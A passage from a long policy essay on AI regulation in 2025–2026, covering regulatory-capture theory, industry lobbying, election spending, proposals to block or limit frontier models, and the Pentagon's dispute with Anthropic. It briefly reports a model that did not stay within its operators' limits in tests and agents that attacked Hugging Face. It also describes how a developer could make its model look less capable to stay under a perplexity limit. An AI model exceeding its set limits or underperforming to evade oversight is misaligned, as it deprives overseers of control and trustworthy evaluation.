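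Orben argues that research has been too slow to show which of these fears were justified, not that all of them were false. AI shares that problem, but some of the people developing AI have resigned to warn that it might kill everybody, and radio engineers did not do that. AI also changes faster than the earlier technologies, so evidence that this year's models are safe is less reassuring about next year's.

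Tyler Austin Harper, a literary scholar, compared the fear of AI to fears in the 1920s in a *New York Times* essay in January 2024. After the First World War, many writers and politicians thought science would help humanity destroy itself. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, robots wipe out almost the whole human race. Harper calls such periods of fear "extinction panics" and links them to the anxiety of elites in times of social upheaval.

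In "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", a 1924 essay that was one of the most famous warnings of that period, Winston Churchill wondered whether a bomb no bigger than an orange might one day destroy a town. Twenty-one years later a single bomb, though much larger than an orange, destroyed Hiroshima. Humanity survived, but Churchill had been right to take the idea seriously. His anxiety may have had the social causes Harper describes and still have been about a real danger.

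CSIS lists other failed predictions, including mass famine and the exhaustion of oil. It also cites a pundit's 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would "kill tens of millions", and replies that Covid killed 7 million, which is the official count. The World Health Organization estimates about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was closer than CSIS suggests.

Such lists are less useful for judging warnings of extinction than warnings of famine or disease, because some of the latter have come true, while nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction of extinction. Lewis accepts that nuclear war once posed an existential threat, and says governments reduced it by dismantling weapons. The feared war did not happen either, perhaps partly because people acted on the fear.

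## Who gains money and influence from safety rules

A law written in response to an alarm costs some companies more than others, even if the alarm is justified. Economists have studied who benefits from such laws, and critics of AI regulation borrow heavily from two of these economists.

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), George Stigler of the University of Chicago argued that industries usually seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He listed four things they want from a government: money, protection from new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, and help in keeping prices up. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, protected them from new competitors and had not let anyone start a trunk airline since 1938.

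If a rule gives five companies $100 million each and costs 100 million customers $6 each, the customers lose $600 million and the companies gain only $500 million. But each company has good reason to hire lobbyists, while no customer will fight over $6. Stigler tested this idea on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the 1930s. States tended to allow heavier lorries where farmers used many of them, and where railways mostly carried freight over distances too long for lorries to compete.

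Bruce Yandle, who had worked as an economist in Washington, added moral campaigners to the theory of regulation in 1983. In his example, Baptists wanted the law to forbid selling alcohol on Sundays, and bootleggers welcomed a day without legal competition. Politicians could quote the Baptists in public while the bootleggers benefited. Andreessen describes the same alliance but uses Prohibition as his example. Yandle's theory doesn't address whether the Baptists are right about alcohol. It is most useful for explaining odd details in a law that help the bootleggers without reducing drinking.

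Malone News offers meat inspection as a precedent. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted the American public in 1906, and Congress passed an inspection law within months. The big Chicago packers had supported federal inspection since 1891, because it got their meat back into European markets. They fought mainly to avoid paying for the inspectors, and the Treasury ended up paying. Smaller packers then had to meet federal requirements too. The big packers gained, but so did people who ate meat that would otherwise have gone uninspected.

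### The charge from Sacks and Vance

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026. In October 2025, after Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote an essay about his fear of systems that are grown more than made, Sacks accused him of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", basing this on his long experience of company spin.

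Sacks could be right even if they were sincere. According to quotations collected by Freedom Bunker, a partisan website, he had called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about" that May, but thought Anthropic was exploiting those worries by hyping them beyond the evidence.

When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Sacks told him to go ahead, in a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had a "duopoly" at the frontier and could slow down without permission, a suspension of antitrust law or a new regulator. He added that they had a selfish reason to be careful, because a damaging cyberattack by one of their models could bring enormous lawsuits. If they insisted on their own regulatory framework, he would take it as proof of regulatory capture.

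The two companies answer that neither can leave the race on its own. Sacks's reply works only if both are far ahead of the others, but at least three companies are at the frontier. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last one leads an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

After Amodei's second essay, at the end of November, Sacks wrote that audits and evaluations are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use, VandeHei and Allen report.

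Sacks also predicted, on a podcast released on 7 November, that Democrats would create a federal department to approve models and use it to censor opinions, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Both predictions could come true at different times, but the second makes the strategy he attributes to Anthropic look reckless, because a company that builds a regulator can't choose who will run it. Anthropic had already learned this in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreigners from two of its models. Anthropic says it had 90 minutes' warning. It couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it had to block everybody.

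Vice President JD Vance said on 14 September that companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". He didn't name a company or say what it hoped to gain, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation*. He had been clearer in Paris in February 2025. *Take JD Vance's AI Speech Literally*, published by From the New World, quotes him saying that the people who demand the strictest rules very often have "an incumbent advantage in the market", and that governments should ask whom a rule is for. That is a good question, but Vance offered no evidence to help answer it.

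### The same bill for a giant and a start-up

Suppose a safety law costs every developer, large or small, $10 million a year in audits, tests and lawyers. The figures are invented. The last column shows what happens if the law exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Share with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |
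| Challenger | $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Medium | $400 million | 2.5% | 0% |
| Start-up | $20 million | 50% | 0% |

Without the exemption, Sacks is clearly right, because the start-up gives up half its revenue and the large developer very little. The exemption reduces the start-up's bill to nothing and shifts the heaviest burden to the challenger, which pays 33 times the share of revenue that the large developer pays.

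An exemption based on revenue also creates a sudden cost for companies that outgrow it. A company with revenue of $495 million and a profit margin of 20 per cent earns $99 million. Once it passes the exemption threshold, it owes $10 million, and it needs revenue of $545 million to earn $99 million again. Some companies would delay growth to stay exempt, though few with a successful AI model would do so for long.

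The actual laws resemble the last column. The main duties in California's SB 53, such as publishing a plan for handling catastrophic risks, apply only to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two thresholds. Illinois's SB 315 covers developers with revenue above $500 million. Anthropic points to such exemptions for smaller developers when critics accuse it of regulatory capture.

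The threshold of 10²⁵ calculations in its own draft bill for Congress is harder to defend, since it is a tenth of the figure in California and New York. The difference is easier to see in money. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training and rents for $2 an hour, which is roughly right for an Nvidia H100. Then:

- 10²⁵ calculations take about 7 million chip-hours and cost $14 million.
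- 10²⁶ cost $140 million.
- 10²⁷, about the size of today's leading models according to Hot Air, cost $1.4 billion.

These sums leave out salaries and failed experiments, but a start-up that has raised $50 million could still cross Anthropic's threshold. Unless the bill also exempted it based on revenue, it would face rules written for companies a thousand times its size. The same start-up could not come near California's threshold. Chips get cheaper, so a threshold set at a fixed number of calculations will cover smaller companies every year.

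Compliance costs matter much less at the frontier. A $10 million compliance bill adds 0.7 per cent to the cost of a $1.4 billion training run, so any company that can pay for the run can also pay for the audit. Delay can hurt more. If a regulator takes three months to approve a model, a start-up with one product and enough money for a year loses a quarter of its remaining time, while a large company keeps selling its older models.

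As Sacks argues about custom models, rules that apply to each model also favour companies with few models. If every model needs a $50,000 check, a laboratory with three models pays $150,000, and a firm that adapts 200 for different clients pays $10 million. Lawmakers can avoid this by regulating the original model and exempting most adaptations. But someone can strip a model's safeguards by adapting it, so the exemption can't cover every adaptation.

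Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that the company with the most to lose is Meta, which has released models that anyone can download. Fixed compliance costs cannot explain that, because a $10 million bill would be less than 0.02 per cent of Meta's 2025 profit of more than $60 billion. But a rule that made developers control their models after release could hurt Meta, because nobody can control a model that is already on other people's computers. Such a rule would help Anthropic and OpenAI, but it would also address a real problem.

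Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objects even to safety rules that exempt companies like his. He argues that if only the richest laboratories have to obey the rules, their lawyers will write them, and newcomers that grow large enough will then have to follow them. His argument fits George Stigler's theory that industries tend to shape regulation for their own benefit. The exemption protects small companies today but gives them little reason to take part when officials settle the details.

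### What the companies lobbied for

If safety rules generally protected the big developers, most of those companies would probably have welcomed them. The table shows how the companies responded to four important measures.

| Measure | In favour | Against, or seeking to weaken it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2021–24 | Most developers praised its general aims | OpenAI, and later Mistral, over duties for general-purpose models | Passed, with such duties |
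| California SB 1047, 2024 | Elon Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Vetoed |
| Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon | Anthropic | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI and Meta | Signed |

Sam Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that he favoured a licensing agency. *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, saying that the federal government should make such rules. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have spared nearly every start-up. Andreessen's venture firm fought it anyway, arguing that it would discourage developers from publishing their models.

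Anthropic has supported binding safety rules more often than its rivals, both in years when the rules had little chance of passing and in years when they passed. This record does not support the idea that the industry is united behind safety rules as a way to shut out competitors. It is still consistent with Stigler's theory, since companies want the rules that suit them and oppose the rest. But a critic who relies on that theory has to show how a particular rule suits the companies that support it.

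Several features of Anthropic's draft bill would suit the company. According to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model's development, and the law might override stronger state laws. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

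thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a defence of the bill by Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying. Cimino wrote that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that left the states unconstrained, that the draft kept state liability law, and that Anthropic would revise the section on overriding state laws. By the end of November Amodei had gone further, saying in passages quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits.

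A shield from liability would be one of the most valuable things a regulator could give the industry. Audits cost a large company little, whereas damages grow with the harm its products do. The Las Vegas Review-Journal, in an editorial reprinted by the Times Leader, suspects the companies want such a shield. Townhall makes a similar point about Amodei's September essay, which did not mention product liability. Amodei has now publicly rejected the shield. Sacks sees a gap between Amodei's "high-minded words" and the "mercenary deeds" of his lobbyists, and the next draft of the bill will show whether Sacks is right.

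Weak laws can serve the industry, just as burdensome ones can. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 study of regulatory capture in the United States. The experts worried mostly that industry would use its influence to get no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which questions policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned the capture of academic research, such as through funding. Seventeen interviews can't show how much influence companies have, but these experts mostly feared the opposite result from the one Sacks fears.

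OpenAI moved towards supporting regulation in September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, when its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four California bills. "The AI policy window is open, for now," he wrote. "We intend to use it." Campaigners often take advantage of public attention, but they rarely say so this openly.

### Two committees and one congressional seat

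AI money also went into the 2026 elections, on both sides. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections), wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI asks for mandatory rules, but its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among the biggest donors to the network, which campaigns against many of the people who write such rules.

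Public First, the rival network, supports stricter rules and has backing from Anthropic and others worried about AI. Anthropic (2026) says it has given $40 million to an associated non-profit, Public First Action, on condition that the money is not spent on elections. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reports that journalists at first assumed the money would pay for campaign advertisements, and that neither organisation corrected them until Transformer asked. The misunderstanding probably helped Public First by making it look richer than it was. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own, and Anthropic employees gave $2.15 million in one quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*.

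*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from official records that the networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. About 42 per cent of it, $21.3 million, concerned Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's most expensive victory still gave the nomination to a supporter of regulation. Employees at OpenAI were so angry about the race that Brockman withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million.

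Estimates of total spending differ. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports more than $63 million for Public First, by the group's own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. A tracker that Stan cites found $79 million in House and Senate races. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, and Public First's won 10 of 17. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because it put so much money into safe seats.

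Neither side has been fully open about its money. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's findings, reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that Meta separately planned to put $65 million into committees for state elections.

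Much of the industry paid to defeat the safety campaign, which counts against the view that the campaign is simply the industry's political arm. The spending also means that Anthropic can no longer describe itself as an outsider to the politics of its own regulation.

### What the companies gave up, and what they got

A company that only wanted an advantage would not accept a serious loss for the sake of safety. In mid-September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* complained that no company had said which model would arrive later because of this caution. Later that month, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably stay within the limits its operators had set. That looks like a real loss, though Sacks would say that customers don't want such a model anyway.

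Headlines exaggerated Anthropic's delay, but it is better documented than critics acknowledge. The company moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. It would halve a three-month lead. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Smaller experiments continue, which will make up some of the lost time.

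Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic has seen the original schedule. But it also notes that the company's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, lists the delay among the risks to investors. Lying in a prospectus is illegal, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. It disclosed the delay five weeks before Amodei used it to argue for legislation. The prospectus doesn't show whether the work was already late.

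Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, after the prospectus and before the essay, and raised $81.3 billion, the largest public offering in history according to UA.News. It had released new versions of two models ten days earlier. The shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the essay came out, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the essay may have had little effect. A reputation for caution is probably worth a good deal to a company that sells to banks and hospitals. The offering also gives Amodei a duty to shareholders, who would lose money if he were too cautious.

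Before it asked for laws, Anthropic also loosened its policy of pausing development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Under the version it adopted in February 2026, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic may have made the change because it was trapped in a race or because it found the promise expensive. Either way, the change weakens the argument that the public can rely on the company's commitments, which strengthens Amodei's case for a law.

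Amodei's proposed speed limit is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model work on the next one, and he wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. Critics say he wants rivals held back while Anthropic catches up. But the limit would apply to Anthropic too, and if every company had to wait the same time after each model, the leader would keep about the same lead.

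### The critics' own money

People who question Amodei's motives are open to the same suspicion. Andreessen's firm has billions of dollars in AI start-ups, including the coding company Cursor, and he is a director of Meta. Strict rules on powerful models could reduce the value of what he owns. He also sits on the president's science and technology council, which Sacks co-chairs. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports $116 million in political contributions from Andreessen and Horowitz over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans.

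*The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that Sacks and his venture firm kept stakes in more than 400 companies with ties to AI while he was making AI policy in the White House. He had sold some large holdings and obtained ethics waivers, and his spokeswoman denied any conflict of interest. His preferred remedy, product liability, suits an investor in small companies. A start-up with few assets can't pay the damages from a catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit costs it much less than an audit would.

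Peter Thiel's interests are mixed. He profits from Palantir, whose chief executive and another co-founder are among Leading the Future's backers, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry's Dark Money*. But his venture firm, Founders Fund, helped lead a funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. If safety rules protected Anthropic from competition, Thiel would make money from the regulation he compares to the work of the Antichrist. His warnings therefore run partly against his interests and deserve some of the credit that Bengio's do.

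Investors also fund the safety groups. Townhall notes that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest donors to AI safety, both invested early in Anthropic. Tallinn led the first round, though Townhall credits Moskovitz. Tallinn helped found a Cambridge research centre on existential risk in 2012, nine years before Anthropic existed, so he did not take up the cause to protect his investment. Some of the groups he supports want to halt the development of more powerful AI, which would sharply reduce the value of his shares.

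The evaluators are a more serious problem, because Amodei's plan would give them official power. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that some of METR's funding came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. The article also reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A firm that can lose a contract that size has a reason to go easy on its client, much as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities.

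Lawmakers could remove much of this conflict without deciding who is sincere. They could have a public body choose the evaluators, fund them through a levy on the companies, and bar them from holding shares in the companies they inspect or taking jobs there for some years afterwards. Companies would lose nothing by agreeing if they wanted only safety, but those hoping for friendly evaluators would have to find a reason to object.

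## What powers governments would get, and what they have done

Even if a public body chose the evaluators fairly, someone would still need the power to act on their findings. Four proposals show how much power people are asking for. Dario Amodei set out his in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). On the day of the second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a memo for OpenAI, described in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar summarized their bill in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

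| Proposal | Main power | Who would hold it | Whom it would bind | Penalty | Check on the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | Blocking the training, internal use or release of a model | A federal agency, helped by licensed evaluators | Companies at or near the frontier | Losing the right to train or use the model | A defined administrative process |
| OpenAI's memo | Limiting how far AI may surpass people | Left open | Frontier developers | Left open | Limits that loosen as safeguards improve |
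| Sanders and Casar's bill | Banning superintelligence and pausing other advanced AI | A new cabinet-level agency | Every person and organisation | Dissolution for companies, up to 20 years in prison for people | An advisory board, and a trial before any prison term |
| MIRI's treaty | Banning large training runs and some research, and tracking chips | A coalition of states led by the US and China | Member states and everyone in them | Sanctions and, as a last resort, force | Members inspect one another |

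### Amodei's power to block

In September Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian ones. Only the first was something Anthropic could do alone. By the end of November he had five principles for a federal law, which Hot Air sets out in detail despite its contempt for them:

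1. Companies assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government can block a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, as some bank supervisors do.
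4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve later ones. An agency can extend the wait.
5. An agency sets safety requirements for each level of capability and blocks models that reach the level without meeting them.

The waiting period limits how often AI can help build its own successor. With a 90-day wait, a company could complete about four rounds a year, even if AI did all the research in an afternoon. A 60-day wait would allow six, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out would allow 26. Research would continue during the wait because the company could keep using its older model.

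The power to block is much larger, and Amodei's requests for it have grown. In June he wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require tests for a short list of dangers, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill then let the government block a model only over an imminent risk of great harm. Under the November principles, an agency could also block a model that posed no imminent risk but lacked the required safeguards, and could do so before the model was trained.

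Brivael Le Pogam, the start-up founder who objected to laws written by the largest laboratories' lawyers, also complains, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. That is slightly unfair, since Amodei wants a defined process for blocking, and American agencies normally have to give reasons that a court can review. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, so one agency would not have a monopoly. But a court might take a year to overturn a bad decision, and an official could interpret "other national-security risks" too broadly.

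Officials can also apply pressure without issuing an order. From 2013, the US Justice Department and some bank regulators discouraged banks from serving payday lenders, whose business was legal in most states. A supervisor who works inside a bank and writes the next report on it has many ways to make a preference known. AI oversight modeled on bank supervision would probably have the same problem, though a law could reduce it by requiring evaluators to put every demand in writing.

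David Sacks is more worried about delay. In August 2026 he attacked an earlier version of the idea, modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line while China won, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

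Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the principles, fears they would do too little. He points out on thezvi that the big laboratories already test their models, so a duty to test changes nothing unless somebody can act on a bad result. He also says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another for its real decisions, and that evaluators have not received the full access companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Le Pogam and Mowshowitz could both be right, since an agency might be too weak to restrain a company that files clever paperwork and still strong enough to punish one the president dislikes.

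### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

Altman and Brockman want "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people AI may become. They argue that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if nobody could understand it. Before passing each threshold, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor what a model is doing.

OpenAI thinks the most promising basis for these thresholds is perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then:

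perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4, and the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Developers now want their models to look as capable as possible, but if this score were used as a legal limit, a company close to the limit would want its model to look less capable. It could easily make the score worse by making the model's predictions less confident, so a regulator would need access to the model itself and could not rely on the company's figures. Perplexity is also a poor measure of skills that a model gains later, when developers train it to carry out long tasks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were dangerous because of how they used their knowledge of text.

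The memo leaves open who would enforce the limits. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports only that, according to Altman and Brockman, the laboratories should not decide alone how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific. It proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect systems, demand audits and restrict their use. The authority would not have regulated weaker models or what an AI may tell its users. A law that also did not regulate what an AI may say would address much of the fear of censorship that Sacks and the Foundation for Freedom Online express.

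### Twenty years in prison

When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, they published a summary but not the full text, Axios noted. Critics are right that the bill threatens people with prison. The summary sets a maximum sentence of 20 years for anyone who violates or circumvents the bans, or tries to. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and the loss of their charter.

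The bill's definition of "superintelligence" matters more than its penalty. Most people use the word for a machine far beyond any human being, but the bill would cover any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Under that wording, an official could plausibly argue that some models already on sale are illegal, and the new agency would supervise their destruction. A separate part of the definition covers systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is closer to what the bill's supporters fear.

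A president who wanted AI stopped could prolong the pause on other advanced AI by leaving the agency's rules unfinished, and one who opposed the law could end the pause quickly with weak rules. The summary describes an advisory board of experts but gives it no vote. Sanders had already introduced a narrower bill in March, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law.

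Sanders's speech of 2 December, in which he called AI a national emergency, gave the government no new powers. The Cato Institute concedes in its reply that he did not invoke legal emergency powers. A senator cannot do so, because only the president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Sanders tried to securitize AI, in Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's sense of the term, but the Senate has not yet accepted his claim.

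The Cato Institute objects that such language makes careful discussion harder, and adds that people have feared thinking machines since at least the 1950s. Its main argument is that American inventors can mostly try things without asking permission, and that Sanders would make them ask first, which would prevent the best outcomes along with the worst. The benefits it lists include better responses to natural disasters, software that spots hazards on building sites, and a system that finds cooling towers likely to harbour the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease.

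None of those examples requires a machine that matches people at everything, so a well-drafted ban on superintelligence would not affect them. The objection is stronger against the definition that Sanders and Casar chose. A general model is useful because it can read satellite photographs, safety manuals and medical reports, but that same versatility might count as matching human performance "across a broad range". Whether the bill would do as much harm as the Cato Institute fears therefore depends on how the agency interpreted a few words.

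### What MIRI's treaty would forbid

The treaty draft would go further than the Sanders bill and apply in many countries at once. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ calculations, about a thousandth of what today's leading models take. At the rental price used earlier for Nvidia's H100 chips, such a run costs about $1.4 million. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need monitoring. Anybody with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to register it and accept inspection. Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (MIRI, 2025) says that people would keep access to current, safe applications.

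Inspectors could ignore anyone with a few gaming machines, which helps to answer Jeremy Howard's fear that governments would have to police home computers. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second and need about five years to reach 10²⁴ calculations. But if researchers found a method that needed only a tenth of the computing power, those 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in six months.

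For that reason the treaty would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. This ban is probably the treaty's greatest threat to liberty, because officials would have to decide which ideas scientists may pursue, whereas they can count chips without reading anybody's work. The ban resembles what Andreessen says officials told him about classifying physics. MIRI would reply that governments restricted research on nuclear weapons and most science carried on.

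Each government would enforce the rules at home, so the treaty would not create Thiel's world state. But it would let members act against countries that had not joined. They would normally begin with sanctions, but if a country was about to build superintelligence, they could sabotage its data centres or attack them as a last resort. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft from If Anyone Builds It, is presented as an illustration by people who say they are not policymakers. Few governments show any sign of wanting such a treaty.

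### Washington turns down the offer

The Trump administration has mostly refused these powers, which is not what we would expect if officials embraced fear of AI because it enlarges the state. In 2025 it backed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Amodei opposed as "far too blunt", according to Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation*. Its main step towards oversight before the autumn of 2026 was a June 2026 executive order that set up cybersecurity reviews of powerful models. The reviews are voluntary, as Open Banker notes.

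On 14 September, two days after Amodei asked for a slower pace, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*. He alleged a conspiracy against AI and data centres, and told traitors and leakers to beware. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, he also said that "whoever wins AI wins".

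The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it gives the government no way to punish a company that breaks it. Gizmodo reported on 4 October that Trump had chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The new title does not by itself let anyone block a model, but the appointment puts an intelligence official in charge of the subject. There were still no new federal laws in early December, as VandeHei and Allen pointed out.

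Trump's rejection of a statute is strong evidence against the idea that governments automatically exploit an alarm, since frightened voters and the companies themselves were asking his government to take more power. It is weaker evidence that he wants less power over AI, because in the same post he boasted that his administration had stopped people such as Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. A statute would have set duties for companies but also limited what the president could demand, so rejecting one preserved his discretion. The position may also change after January 2027, when the Democrats take control of Congress. The Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* gives that date as the background to Amodei's second essay.

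### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government's harshest act against an AI company in 2026 arose from a dispute over military contract terms, not extinction risk. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon forbade mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts allow any lawful use. In late February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until the evening of the 27th to drop both limits.

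Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, or to use the Defense Production Act to remove the company's safeguards. The act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry. President Biden had based his reporting rules for AI companies on it.

Amodei refused. Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave those that relied on them six months to switch. Hegseth applied the supply-chain label, which officials had normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night.

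The Pentagon's case deserves consideration because Anthropic, unlike the government, is unelected, and a company that sells fighter jets does not get to approve their missions. Officials also said they had no plans for either use that Anthropic prohibited. Anthropic replied that the law had not kept up with AI. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and browsing from data brokers without a warrant, so much surveillance would count as lawful use. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from another company. The supply-chain label went further by also threatening Anthropic's business with other military contractors.

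Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different preliminary rulings. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, suspended the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second supply-chain order, issued under a different statute, while it considered the case. Anthropic could therefore keep selling to most of the government but remained shut out of Pentagon contracts.

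In this dispute, the limits a company set in the name of safety restricted state power, and officials used the language of security to attack them. Libertarians who see safety as a cover for control have to explain that. They can answer that the dispute shows how a government would use any new power over AI companies. Hegseth had to use a procurement rule to punish Anthropic, and the power to block training that Amodei proposed would have been much more effective.

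### Europe's law and its exemption

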